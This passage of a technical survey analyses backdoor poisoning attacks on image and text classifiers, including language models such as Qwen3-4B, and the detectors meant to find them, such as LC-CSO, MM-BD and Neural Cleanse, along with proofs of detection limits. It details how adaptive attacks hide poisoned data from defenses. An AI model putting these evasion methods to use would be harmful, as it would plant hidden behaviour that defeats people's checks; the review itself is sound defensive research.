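| BProm | Output probabilities for all classes | 1% to 10% of the test set, plus an unrelated image set | The whole network |

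Someone who downloads a network can use TED++ but usually not FLARE, while a company that buys training data can use FLARE before it releases anything. BProm also works for a network behind an online service, provided the service returns full probabilities rather than only the predicted class. BProm doesn't identify the target class, but TED++ does so indirectly, because the network's prediction for a triggered image is the attacker's target.

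Huang and colleagues recommend checking the whole network first, because an input-level detector may reject many harmless images if there is no backdoor. As evidence, they report that TeCo, one such detector, scored 0.81 on a network with a BadNets backdoor and 0.45 on a clean one. But a patch has no special effect in a clean network, so even a good detector should score about 0.5 there. The score also doesn't measure how many harmless images the detector would reject, which depends on its threshold.

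## Latent-class poisoning and text classifiers: two later uses of the penalty

Every attack described so far relies on a trigger, but an attacker can do without one. Suppose a company trains a classifier for dogs and trucks, and the attacker adds photographs of aeroplanes labelled "dog" to the training set. The network learns to label any ordinary picture of an aeroplane "dog". In their June 2026 follow-up, Yang and colleagues call this a latent-class attack, because the network isn't supposed to recognise the added class. They suggest that it could defeat an access-control system or make a classifier label an unknown kind of foe as a friend. The defender's clean set contains only dogs and trucks, so testing the network on it doesn't reveal the attack.

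Although they describe the attack as new, it closely resembles earlier ones. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) describes an attacker who adds five slightly noisy copies of his own face photo to a training set, labelled as someone with access to most of a building. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes "truck" to attack a CIFAR-10 classifier that many users trained together. In both cases, an ordinary photograph is enough to activate the backdoor. The 2026 attack mislabels a whole unknown class instead of one face or a rare kind of plane. The attempt to find such a class in the finished network is more novel than the attack.

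### A search that avoids every known class

The new detector, LC-CSO, searches for any input that the network classifies confidently, instead of testing one class at a time. It therefore has to avoid the features of all the known classes. If it avoided only dog features, it could find an input with truck features.

LC-CSO learns a mask for each class as before and averages the masked feature vectors of that class's clean images. With μₖ for this average and K for the number of known classes, the penalty for a candidate z is

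C(z) = the average, over the K classes, of max(0, cos(h(z), μₖ))

The search minimises C(z) + βH(z), where H(z) is the entropy of the network's output probabilities. Entropy measures uncertainty. It is zero when one class has all the probability, and ln K when the K classes share it equally.

The search result depends on the starting point, so LC-CSO repeats the search from 64 random starting points. It discards results below a minimum confidence and keeps the remaining one with the lowest penalty. If that penalty is below a second threshold, LC-CSO reports an attack and the class the network assigned to that result. If no result reaches the minimum confidence, it reports the network as clean.

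In the dog-and-truck network, we can replace the patch feature with wings. The average masked dog is (2.5, 0, 0) and the average masked truck is (0, 2.5, 0). Wings raise the "dog" logit with a weight of 3 in the attacked network and have no effect in a clean one.

| Candidate | Penalty | Confidence, attacked network | Confidence, clean network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fur alone, (3, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 99.8% | 99.8% |
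| Wings alone, (0, 0, 3) | 0 | 99.99% | 50% |

Only the attacked network has a candidate that is both confident and unlike the known classes.

Yang and colleagues set β to 0.0005, which gives the confidence term very little weight. With nine classes, the entropy is at most 2.2, so the term is at most 0.0011. No gain in confidence can offset an increase in average similarity larger than that. However, the penalty is exactly zero for any candidate that points away from all nine averages, so only confidence matters among such candidates.

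### Ninety attacked networks and ten clean ones

The tests used CIFAR-10 and ten classes of TinyImageNet. For each dataset, Yang and colleagues trained 90 attacked networks, one for every ordered pair of hidden class and target class. They relabelled all the training images of the hidden class as the target class, so half of the pictures labelled "dog" might really be aeroplanes. They also trained ten clean networks, leaving out one class each time. The detector had 30 clean test images for each of the nine known classes.

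The first row of the table gives the share of new hidden-class images that the network assigned to the target. The last three rows give the area under the ROC curve.

| | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, 10 classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack success rate | 93.4% | 77.2% |
| Accuracy on known classes, attacked networks | 93.0% | 72.6% |
| Accuracy on known classes, clean networks | 93.5% | 74.0% |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.60 | 0.36 |
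| MM-BD | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| LC-CSO | 0.89 | 0.77 |

Even without an attack, a clean network has to assign an unknown aeroplane to one of nine classes, and it might often choose the target class. Averaged over all the pairs, however, it would do so only 11% of the time, because its rates for the nine classes add up to 100%. The attack therefore clearly works, and the attacked networks recognise the hidden class about as reliably as the declared ones.

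For the detection scores, an attacked network counts as detected only if the detector also names the right target. Under this rule, random guessing would score about 0.06 rather than 0.5, so even Neural Cleanse's 0.36 is better than chance. The score also can't exceed the share of attacked networks for which the detector names the right target. If Yang and colleagues applied the rule along the whole curve, LC-CSO named the right target in at least 89% of the attacked CIFAR-10 networks.

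The false-alarm result is much less certain, because with only ten clean networks, a different score for one of them could change the area by up to 0.1. This also makes the tests of β hard to interpret. The area was 0.85 with β at zero, 0.89 at 0.0005 and 0.81 at 0.01. Still, the result at zero suggests that the penalty and the final confidence check account for most of the performance, since the search ignores confidence when β is zero.

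A defender would also have to choose the two thresholds, but Yang and colleagues don't give values for either. LC-CSO produces one number for the whole network, so the defender can't compare classes and has no obvious way to tell whether a penalty of, say, 0.02 is suspiciously low.

Yang and colleagues didn't test MM-BD with the original penalty, so we don't know how much LC-CSO gains by avoiding all the classes at once. They also tested only attacks that relabel a whole class, which makes up 10% of the training images. An attacker who wants to get one person through a door might need to relabel far fewer images. Wang and colleagues argue that gradient-based methods are unlikely to find backdoors that affect only extremely rare inputs, and 64 random starting points may not be enough to overcome this.

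### Drawing the hidden class

If LC-CSO reports an attack, its best candidate should contain features of the hidden class. But a search that adjusts pixels directly usually produces fine-grained noise that people can't interpret. To make clearer pictures, Yang and colleagues keep the same objective but represent the image as a sum of waves and adjust the strength of each wave, known as its Fourier coefficient.

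Before turning the coefficients into an image, the method multiplies each one by 1/ρᵅ, where ρ is the wave's frequency in cycles per pixel and α sets how strongly to favour coarse patterns. In a 32×32 image, a wave with one cycle across the width has a frequency of 1/32, and a wave that alternates from pixel to pixel has a frequency of 1/2. With α = 1, the factors are 32 and 2, so the same change to a coefficient has 16 times as much effect on the coarse wave as on the fine one, and large shapes tend to appear first in the search.

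Yang and colleagues show the results for all 90 CIFAR-10 pairs. They see crosses like the body and wings of a plane when the hidden class is "airplane", triangular sails for "ship", antlers for "deer" and green textures for "frog". Such pictures would help a defender see what to look for. However, Yang and colleagues knew the hidden class when they described the pictures. In a better test, people who don't know the hidden class would try to name it, and some of the pictures would come from clean networks.

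### Hidden classes and rare subtypes

LC-CSO detects any direction that the clean images don't cover and that leads to a confident prediction of a known class. A hidden class produces such a direction, but so could an unpoisoned class if the clean set is missing one of its varieties.

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, such as "airplane and dog", and trained a ResNet18 on the five labels. The features of each merged class still formed two separate groups. The researchers clustered these features to reconstruct ten labels, and a simple classifier trained on these labels reached over 93% accuracy on the original test set. Although nobody had attacked this network, it had learned to give two kinds of image the same label, as a network does when an attacker labels airplanes "dog".

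The two networks could have identical weights if they were trained on the same images. The only difference is the label's intended meaning, which the defender can express only through the clean set. If the clean images for the class "airplane and dog" include both airplanes and dogs, the penalty covers both, but if they are all dogs, LC-CSO should treat the airplanes as a hidden class.

A random sample of 30 images will almost certainly include some from each half of a class, but it can easily miss a rare variety. If 2% of the trucks in the training data are fire engines, there is a 55% chance that none of the 30 clean trucks is one. Even if the sample included one fire engine, it would hardly help, because each image contributes only a thirtieth of the average. If the fire engine's features were orthogonal to those of the other trucks and equally strong, its similarity to the average would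 be about 0.03. The clean networks in the tests used the ordinary CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet classes, so the results don't show how often LC-CSO would raise a false alarm on classes that are meant to be broad.

The merged classes also suggest how LC-CSO could miss an attack. Late in training, the features of images with the same label moved much closer together, but the two groups remained distinguishable. If aeroplanes labelled "dog" end up with nearly the same features as dogs, the penalty will steer the search away from the aeroplane features too. This effect may be weaker at the last convolutional layer, where LC-CSO measures features, than at the very end of the network.

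### Text classifiers: comparing changes

Li and colleagues adapted the penalty to language models that answer with one of a few fixed labels, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. The trigger is a word or phrase that the attacker adds to the text. A defender can't adjust text gradually like pixels, and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows over three quadrillion three-token triggers.

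Natural triggers are also common. Li and colleagues trained Flan-T5-small on film reviews, and poisoned 0.5% of the data by adding "Tell me seriously." to negative reviews and labelling them "positive". The trigger worked every time. They then appended each of about 30,000 tokens to negative reviews and ranked the tokens by how far each moved the prediction towards "positive". "Effective" came first and "adept" third, while "seriously" came 830th. Forbidding positive words wouldn't solve this, because the poisoned model rates "seriously" on its own as positive with a probability of at least 98%.

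The penalty has to separate words that make a review more positive from words that change the label in some other way. Let h(x) be the features of a negative review, h(x, z) its features after adding a candidate trigger z, and h(x′) the features of a positive review. Li and colleagues considered two penalties, both averaged over many pairs of reviews:

cos(h(x, z) − h(x), h(x′))

cos(h(x, z) − h(x), h(x′) − h(x))

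The first compares the change caused by the candidate trigger with the features of positive reviews, and the second with the change that would turn the negative review into a positive one.

A three-feature example shows why this matters. Suppose the first feature is 10 for every review, because each one comes with the same question about its sentiment. The second feature is sentiment, and the third responds to the trigger. A negative review is (10, −1, 0) and a positive one is (10, 1, 0).

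| Added text | Change in features | First penalty | Second penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A positive word | (0, 1, 0) | 0.10 | 1 |
| A word that raises only the shared feature | (1, 0, 0) | 0.995 | 0 |
| The trigger | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

The first penalty mostly measures the shared feature and barely notices the positive word. Subtracting h(x) removes what the reviews have in common.

With the second penalty at a weight of 50, "seriously" (average cosine similarity 0.10) rose from rank 830 to rank 2, and "Effective" (0.33) fell to 2,354. The new ranks can't all be correct, because "Infectious" ranks above "MUST" despite doing worse on both the prediction and the penalty. The improvement for "seriously" is still believable, because its penalty is less than half that of any word in the original top ten.

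Li and colleagues then built longer triggers by keeping the 20 best candidates and adding one token at a time. The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B, a larger model that sorted questions into seven topics. The results cover ten networks for each attack and ten clean ones, and the trigger was again "Tell me seriously". The last column combines both attacks.

| Penalty | Clean-label attacks detected | Dirty-label attacks detected | Clean networks flagged | Trigger words recovered |
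| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 10 | 13 of 60 |
| First | 3 | 3 | 5 | 22 of 60 |
| Second | 10 | 9 | 1 | 55 of 60 |

This search is slow, taking about 23 hours on a much smaller model. A version that optimises continuous vectors instead of real words took 20 minutes but detected slightly fewer backdoors. The method can also fail when the trigger itself is positive. It detected the backdoor in all ten networks with the trigger "magnificent" but in none of the ten with "fabulous magnificent". Li and colleagues reply that a filter for out-of-place words removes this trigger, and that other positive words often activate the backdoor too.

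### Source features in the image penalty

The image penalty doesn't subtract the original picture's features, so it can count features that the picture already had as part of the trigger's effect. The furry patched truck, (1, 2, 2), had a penalty of 0.33 for "dog", all of it from fur that was there before the patch. The patch changed the features by (0, 0, 2), which is orthogonal to the difference between the dogs and the truck.

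Real photographs have the same problem. Yang and colleagues point out that dogs, cats, horses and frogs all have eyes and legs. When Neural Cleanse or PT-RED alters a picture of a cat, the penalty can favor changes that hide the cat's eyes. This could make the real target's change larger and the backdoor harder to detect. Comparing changes would remove this incentive, but the fix wouldn't carry over directly to MM-BD, which has no original photograph to subtract.

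The text results don't show that the image penalty is wrong. The image version uses class masks, which may already remove some shared features, and it ignores negative similarities. The text version has no class masks and counts negative similarities, although on images, detection got worse with a single shared mask and also when negative similarities were counted. Neither group has compared changes on images, but this would be easy to test with Neural Cleanse and PT-RED.

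## Measured overlap between trigger features and class features

The orthogonality penalty can separate a trigger from the target class only if the two use different features. Yang and colleagues measured the overlap between these features for the triggers they had planted in their CIFAR-10 networks. Adding the trigger made images slightly less similar to the target class inside the network for six of the eight attacks, and much more similar for the other two.

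### Source images before and after the trigger

Yang and colleagues measure how similar images from other classes with the trigger added are to clean target images. They use an average cosine similarity like the one in the penalty, again with the target class's mask and with negative similarities counted as zero. For comparison, they repeat the calculation with images from other classes without the trigger, and again with clean target images only.

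The table gives the results at the last convolutional layer. The last column shows the detection accuracy of MM-BD with the penalty in the all-to-one tests, which used the same eight attacks.

| Attack | Source with trigger vs target | Source without trigger vs target | Target vs target | Detection accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets patch | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 92% |
| Chessboard | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 100% |
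| One-pixel | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 100% |
| Blend | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 100% |
| WaNet | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 88% |
| Label-consistent | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.77 | 76% |
| Input-aware (IAD) | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.74 | 84% |
| Bpp | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 36% |

In the first six rows, the network assigns the triggered images to the target class although their features resemble that class slightly less than they did without the trigger. The dog-and-truck network does the same. A truck with a little fur, (1, 2, 0), has a cosine similarity of 0.45 to the masked dog, (2, 0, 0). Adding the patch changes the truck's vector to (1, 2, 2) and lowers the similarity to 0.33. The fur component stays the same, but the patch lengthens the vector in a direction where the masked dog's component is zero.

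With IAD and Bpp, the similarity more than doubles. The trigger closes about 68% of the gap between source and target images for IAD, and 79% for Bpp. The obvious explanation is that these triggers activate the target class's natural features. If so, the penalty would suppress part of the trigger too.

However, a trigger can also raise the similarity by removing source features. If it hides the furry truck's wheels and sets the patch feature to 1, the vector becomes (1, 0, 1) and its similarity to the dog rises from 0.45 to 0.71, even though the trigger adds no fur. The measurements show that the whole image becomes more like the target class, but not which features change the network's prediction.

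If we leave out the label-consistent attack, detection accuracy falls or stays the same as the overlap grows. But MM-BD without the penalty follows nearly the same pattern, although it doesn't use the overlap. The penalty improved detection of both high-overlap attacks. The label-consistent backdoor is also hard to detect despite its low overlap, so overlap can't be the only reason for missed backdoors.

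### From edges to objects

Yang and colleagues also measured the overlap at three earlier layers. Similarities at different layers are hard to compare directly, because target images resemble each other more at some layers than at others. This table therefore shows the similarity between triggered and target images divided by the similarity of target images to each other.

| Attack | 5th layer | 9th layer | 13th layer | 17th (last) layer |
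| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets patch | 83% | 81% | 64% | 57% |
| Chessboard | 100% | 94% | 68% | 58% |
| One-pixel | 95% | 86% | 72% | 38% |
| Blend | 87% | 81% | 65% | 40% |
| WaNet | 91% | 91% | 95% | 54% |
| Label-consistent | 78% | 79% | 61% | 29% |
| IAD | 88% | 94% | 90% | 78% |
| Bpp | 61% | 96% | 79% | 86% |

The high values at the 5th layer probably come from edges and textures that many classes share, not from the triggers. Yang and colleagues don't report values at these layers for source images without the trigger, so we can't subtract the similarity that exists without it.

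The paper uses the measurements to justify computing the penalty at a late layer. This makes sense for six of the attacks, although the overlap doesn't always fall with depth. For BadNets, it rises from 0.21 at the 13th layer to 0.32 at the last layer. But the similarity among target images rises more, from 0.33 to 0.56, so triggered images become easier to tell apart from target images.

WaNet's warped images are almost as similar to target images as target images are to each other until at least the 13th layer. This fits BTI-DBF's poor results on WaNet when Xu and colleagues split the network at the 11th layer. Bpp shows no such late separation, so moving the split among the last few layers may not help much against it.

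### A trigger made from a dog's face

Yang and colleagues tested the penalty against a trigger designed to resemble the target class. They blended parts of a dog's face into pictures of other classes, with "dog" as the target. A higher blend ratio makes the face more visible. The table shows some of the results, again with MM-BD and the penalty.

| Blend ratio | Triggered images vs dogs | Dogs vs dogs | Attack success rate | Detection accuracy |
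| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 88.33% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 97.22% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 99.86% | 96% |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 100% | 90% |

At a ratio of 0.8, triggered images are nearly as similar to dogs as dogs are to each other, but the detector finds the right target in 90% of trials. Bpp has almost the same overlap, but the detector finds it in only 36% of trials.

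An average similarity can hide a direction that only the trigger uses. Suppose every dog's feature vector has length 1, with a component of length 0.82 in a direction that all dogs share and a component of length 0.57 in a direction of its own. If these individual directions are orthogonal to each other and to the shared one, the cosine similarity between two dogs is 0.82 × 0.82, or 0.67.

A triggered image could have 0.78 of the shared dog direction and about 0.62 of a separate trigger direction. Its similarity to each dog is then 0.78 × 0.82, or 0.64. The 0.78 and 0.64 match the last row of the table. But a candidate made only of the trigger direction has no similarity to any dog, so its penalty is zero. MM-BD doesn't have to reproduce a real triggered image, so it may be able to leave out the dog part. We would need the individual feature vectors to know whether this happens in the actual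 networks.

The dog-face test may also show more overlap than the penalty would, because Yang and colleagues describe masking the triggered image's features in the test, whereas the penalty masks the clean images' features. The dog mask (1, 0, 0) turns the furry patched truck (1, 2, 2) into (1, 0, 0), which has a similarity of 1 to the dog (2, 0, 0). The penalty compares the truck's full vector with the masked dog, giving a similarity of 0.33. A trigger could therefore have a high measured overlap and still receive a small penalty.

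Counting negative similarities as zero raises the measured values too. If half of the comparisons give 0.3 and half give −0.3, their average is zero, but the measured overlap is 0.15. Some of the overlap for ordinary triggers may come from this rule rather than from shared features.

The dog-face results don't show how much the penalty helped. At λ = 400, the difference between similarities of 0.64 and 0.67 amounts to only 12 units of margin, so the penalty would barely favour a triggered image over a real dog. MM-BD might have found many of these backdoors without the penalty, but Yang and colleagues don't report that comparison or the poisoning rate.

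The test is less worrying for a defender at high blend ratios because, as Yang and colleagues note, the dog features become quite visible in the pictures. Some of these attacks may also work partly without a backdoor, as Liu and colleagues' dog-picture patches did.

### Attacks that hide poisoned training images

Many older defences examine the training set and assume that poisoned images form a separate cluster in the network's feature space. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* and offered two explanations for why the clusters form. The network may need a very strong trigger signal to override an image's natural features, or it may learn the trigger as a shortcut that has little to do with its main task.

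The separation was measured with the silhouette score. For each image, the score takes the average distance to images in the nearest other group, subtracts the average distance to other images in its own group, and divides by the larger of the two. An image at an average distance of 2 from its own group and 4 from the nearest other group scores 0.5. A score near zero means the groups overlap.

On CIFAR-10, six ordinary attacks with 150 poisoned images had average scores between 0.26 and 0.47. SPECTRE, a defence that looks for outliers among the training images' features, removed at least 96% of the poisoned images in each case. Qi and colleagues built two attacks, Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch, that discourage the network from learning a simple link between trigger and target and make the poisoned images more varied. These two attacks had scores of 0.11 and 0.09, and SPECTRE removed 6.9%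 and 0% of their poisoned images.

Some separation between poisoned and clean images was still visible when Qi and colleagues used their knowledge of which images were poisoned to find the best linear boundary. The attacks also became much easier to detect with 1,000 poisoned images, and strengthening the countermeasure in Adaptive-Blend made that attack less successful.

Reducing the number of poisoned images doesn't have the same effect as these attacks. When an ordinary Blend attack used only 50 poisoned images, SPECTRE still removed 84% of them. The network can therefore separate trigger features from class features even at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, so a backdoor that MM-BD misses at such a rate may be weak rather than well hidden.

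Yang and colleagues tested their detector on ten networks with Adaptive-Blend backdoors, which worked on 90.56% of images. MM-BD with the penalty found the right target in 98% of trials. They don't report a result without the penalty for this attack either.

Measurements by Tajalli and colleagues suggest why the attack evades defences that examine training images but doesn't evade MM-BD. They compared it with ordinary Blend on ResNet18 networks for CIFAR-10, both at a poisoning rate of 0.3%:

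| Attack | Attack success rate | Silhouette score, poisoned training images | Distribution distance, triggered test images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blend | 94.8% | 0.28 | 2.08 |
| Adaptive-Blend | 87.9% | 0.15 | 2.10 |

The last column shows how far the trigger shifts the distribution of features along directions that distinguish triggered images from clean ones. The shift is practically the same for both attacks. Adaptive-Blend uses a stronger trigger at test time than in the training data, so it can hide the triggered training images without weakening the trigger's effect on test images. Hiding them doesn't help against MM-BD, which doesn't use the training images.

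### Separate clusters with similar directions

The measurements for Bpp seem to conflict. Yang and colleagues report that its triggered images are almost as similar to target-class images as target-class images are to each other. But Tajalli and colleagues measured a silhouette score of 0.50 for Bpp at a 5% poisoning rate, which indicates that the poisoned images form a clearly separate group. The score for BadNets was about the same, at 0.51.

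Triggered images can be similar to dogs on average and still form a tight cluster of their own. In the dog-face example, the distance between two dogs is 0.81, and the distance between a dog and a triggered image is only slightly larger, at 0.85. But if the triggered images all have the same two parts, the distance between any two of them is zero.

The two results also come from different networks and poisoning rates. Tajalli and colleagues compute the silhouette score after t-SNE, a method that arranges the feature vectors on a map and mainly preserves which points are close together, so distances on the map can be misleading. These problems make the comparison uncertain, but the main difference is that a silhouette score compares distances within and between groups, whereas the overlap compares directions and doesn't measure how closely the triggered images resemble each other.

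Across their attacks and datasets, Tajalli and colleagues found an average rank correlation of 0.61 between different feature measures on the same dataset, where 1 would mean the measures always rank the attacks in the same order. Using several feature measures is therefore safer than relying on one. The correlation between changes to the image and changes to the features was −0.09.

A failed attack can also look well hidden. On a small vision transformer, the Bpp attack worked on only 3.47% of images, and its distribution distance was 0.02. The triggered images stayed close to the clean ones because the network had hardly learned the backdoor.

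### More control over training

Yang and colleagues tested MM-BD on two attacks in which the attacker has more control over training than in ordinary data poisoning. DRUPE poisons a pretrained feature extractor that others then use to build classifiers, and makes the features of triggered images fit the distribution of clean image features. The bypassing attack trains the classifier together with a second network that is trained to distinguish triggered features from clean ones, so the classifier learns to make them indistinguishable.

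The penalty raised detection accuracy from 4% to 60% for DRUPE and from 0% to 40% for the bypassing attack, so the detector still misses the bypassing attack more often than not. The DRUPE test used an extractor trained on CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign classifiers, so its 60% isn't directly comparable with the other CIFAR-10 results.

Yang and colleagues don't report the overlap for either attack. The attacks may have hidden the trigger among the class's natural features or made it harder to find in some other way. The improvement with the penalty suggests that some usable trigger features remain outside the directions the penalty suppresses.

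### Orthogonal features and orthogonal gradients

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) use "orthogonality" in a different sense in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*. They treat recognizing clean images and responding to the trigger as two tasks and measure the angle between their gradients. A gradient shows how the loss changes with each of the network's weights, and training takes small steps in the opposite direction. If the two gradients are orthogonal, a small step that improves the clean task has almost no effect on the backdoor task.

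This helps explain why a backdoor can survive continued training on clean images. In the tests, networks learned the backdoor within about ten passes through the data and kept it while their accuracy on clean images gradually improved.

Two images can have orthogonal gradients even if their features are not orthogonal. At a linear final layer trained with cross-entropy, each image's gradient is the product of its feature vector and an error vector (the difference between the predicted and desired class probabilities). The cosine similarity of two gradients is therefore the similarity of the features multiplied by the similarity of the errors. If the features have a similarity of 0.8 and the errors 0.25, the gradients have a similarity of 0.2, which is an angle of about 78 degrees.

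Zhang and colleagues measured this angle over the whole network, using batches of 1,024 images. They also measured linearity, or how well a straight-line relationship predicts the outputs of the neurons involved in the backdoor from their inputs. The table gives some of their results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Neural Cleanse reports a backdoor if its index is above 2.

| Attack | Angle between gradients | Linearity | Neural Cleanse index |
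| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | 78.79° | 0.99 | 7.77 |
| Blend | 72.63° | 1.00 | 5.67 |
| SIG | 72.16° | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| IAD | 70.72° | 0.99 | 1.56 |
| WaNet | 65.44° | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Reflection | 61.03° | 0.88 | 1.80 |
| Composite | 42.95° | 0.68 | 1.61 |

One paper treats an angle of about 70 degrees as orthogonal in a deep network. By this standard, IAD is orthogonal and WaNet isn't, but IAD has much higher feature overlap at the last layer, so neither measurement can substitute for the other.

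Zhang and colleagues conclude that existing defences are particularly weak against attacks with low orthogonality or linearity. The composite attack, whose trigger combines objects from other classes, fits this conclusion well. But IAD scores high on both measures, and all three model-level detectors in the study missed it on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues also tested WaNet's warping without its usual training procedure. The orthogonality angle was only 60 to 64 degrees, but Neural Cleanse found the backdoor at every poisoning rate tested. The training procedure evidently affects detection in ways the angle doesn't measure.

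The poisoning rate had little effect on the angle. For a patch, the angle was 78 degrees with 1% of images poisoned and 80 degrees with 50%. Restricting the attack to one source class had a much larger effect. When Zhang and colleagues trained the network to ignore the patch on all other classes, the angle fell to between 47 and 50 degrees. The Neural Cleanse index also fell, from 5.1 for the ordinary patch at a 10% poisoning rate to between 2.3 and 2.8.

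This resembles the mixed-label attack, which also lowered detection rates. If a patch is meant to turn only trucks into dogs, the network must recognise both the truck and the patch, so the backdoor shares features that the network ordinarily uses to recognise trucks. The orthogonality penalty for "dog" suppresses only dog features, so the search can still combine truck features with the patch, even though the gradients of the two tasks are far from orthogonal.

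## Two theoretical limits on telling triggers from natural features

The researchers who measured the overlap between trigger features and class features had planted the triggers themselves, so they knew what to look for. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc et al., 2023) argues that a defender who lacks this knowledge must assume something about natural images or about the attacker, because otherwise nothing distinguishes a trigger from any other feature in the data.

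### Cats in hats

Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet's training set and left the labels unchanged. When they added a hat to a picture of something else, the trained network was more likely to classify it as a cat. A cat wearing a hat is unusual but possible, and the label "cat" is correct.

Suppose an attacker plants a backdoor by adding photographs of cats in hats to a training set. If people had really taken those same photographs, the training set would be identical, and training would produce the same network without an attacker. No test of the network or the training images could therefore tell whether the association was planted or learned from ordinary data. Networks do learn such associations without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet network classify it as "tennis ball", and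 Tao and colleagues found natural triggers in every network they searched.

The argument rests on examples rather than a theorem, but its conclusion is hard to avoid. Every defence needs an assumption, which an attacker can try to violate. Neural Cleanse assumes a small trigger, but an attacker can use a large one, such as a hat. CSO assumes that trigger features are nearly inactive on clean images of the target class.

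### The strongest feature in the training set

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an image, such as having cat ears, rather than an entry of h(x).

To define strength, they imagine training many networks on random parts of the training set. Let g(k) be the average margin of the labelled class on images that have the feature, when exactly k other images with the feature were in the training data. The strength is the gain from one more such image:

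s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Training a network on a picture of a rare dog breed helps it a lot with other pictures of that breed, so the breed is a strong feature. Adding one more picture with some sky in it changes little.

If p training images carry the trigger and each network trains on a share α of the data, each network sees about αp triggered images. The assumption is that the trigger's strength at αp exceeds that of every other feature shared by p images by at least a fixed amount. In support, Khaddaj and colleagues point out that poisoning must raise the margin on triggered images from low to high for an attack to succeed. If the margin rises from −5 to 5, the average strength is 10/p, so the strength must be at least 10/p for some number of poisoned images, though not necessarily for αp.

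Their algorithm looks for images that help the network classify each other:

1. Train 100,000 small networks on random halves of the training set.
2. For each training image, fit a linear formula that predicts the margin on it from which other images the network trained on.
3. Use the formulas' weights to search for groups of images that help each other much more than other images help them.
4. Repeat the search for ten group sizes and 1,000 starting points each, and remove the 10% of images that appear most often, giving more weight to small groups.

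If the assumption holds by a wide enough margin and the linear formulas are accurate, the best group of size p is exactly the set of poisoned images. But the defender doesn't know p, and the search may miss the best group.

In eight tests on CIFAR-10, retraining on the remaining images reduced attack success rates from 16–99% to 0.8–3.6%. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Each test took about a day on 16 graphics cards. A rival method, which assumes that poisoned images don't help the network classify clean ones, left a slightly lower success rate in six of the tests but did much worse in the other two, which used clean-label attacks. The results therefore support the algorithm more than they support this assumption.

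### Weak triggers and rare breeds

The assumption failed at first for one of the stronger attacks. With 5% of the images poisoned, a random half of the training set contained about 1,250 poisoned images. The network had already learned the trigger so well from these that another example made no difference, so the trigger's strength was close to zero. Khaddaj and colleagues fixed this by training on 30% of the data instead of half, but they found the problem by looking at the poisoned images, which a defender can't do.

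A backdoor with few poisoned images may fit the assumption better. If the margin rises by 10 in both cases, the average strength is 0.2 with 50 poisoned images but only 0.004 with 2,500. A backdoor that barely stands out to MM-BD could therefore be strong by this measure. But it would compete with other features shared by about 50 images, such as rare breeds or near-duplicate photographs, which can be strong for the same reason. Khaddaj and colleagues didn't test this, since their smallest attack used 750 poisoned images. However, they detected two clean-label attacks that worked on only 16% and 26% of images, so a low success rate doesn't necessarily make the method fail.

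Their check of the assumption doesn't settle the matter either. They measured whether extra poisoned images helped the network more with poisoned images than with clean ones. This shows that the trigger has some strength, but it doesn't compare the trigger with a rare breed. The search compares the two, and its scores separated poisoned from clean images less well, with areas under the ROC curve between 0.74 and 0.96.

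Attacks designed to evade outlier tests could be harder to detect. Adaptive-Patch, for example, includes correctly labelled patched images, which weaken the link between the patch and the target class, so the average strength of the patch may be small. The search might still find the mislabelled images as a separate group, but the experiments included no attack of this kind.

Khaddaj and colleagues reply that any feature stronger than the attacker's trigger would make a more effective trigger, so a defence has no reason to single out the attacker's. This isn't fully convincing, because an attacker can't easily add some natural features, such as the appearance of a rare breed, to a picture of a truck.

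### What a trusted clean set can settle

CSO and similar methods can address the indistinguishability argument because their clean images can provide evidence that a feature is absent from a natural class. If natural images of dogs never contain the attacker's patch, a network that classifies an image as "dog" because of the patch is wrong to do so, whether or not an attacker trained it to.

Ten clean images are weak evidence that a class lacks a feature. If 26% of cats wore hats, a random sample of ten cats would still have a 5% chance of including no hats. With 100 images, the same 5% chance applies to a feature found in 3% of the class. A natural feature missing from the sample can cause a false alarm on a clean network, as when a sample of trucks includes no fire engines.

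A larger sample of clean images doesn't help detect a trigger made of natural features. If many of the clean cats wear hats, the penalty steers the search away from hats, including the hat the attacker uses as a trigger.

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove a general limit. They give the detector more than any real defender has, namely the training set and complete knowledge of the distribution of natural data. The detector must work for every natural distribution and every attack whose poisoned data overlaps with natural data by at most β, where 0 means no overlap. If there are K possible labelled images and the detector may be wrong with probability α, the training set must contain at least roughly

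√(βK ln(1/(2α)))

images. For a million possible images, β = 0.5 and α = 0.1, this is about 900. For pictures the size of CIFAR-10's, it is a number with about 3,700 digits. The number of clean images doesn't appear in the bound, and a detector that has only the network and a clean set can't do better.

Suppose the attacker takes every poisoned image from a secret half of all natural images. Each one could then be an ordinary photograph. A defender could detect the attack only from an unusual number of repeated images, and repeats are very rare when so many images are possible.

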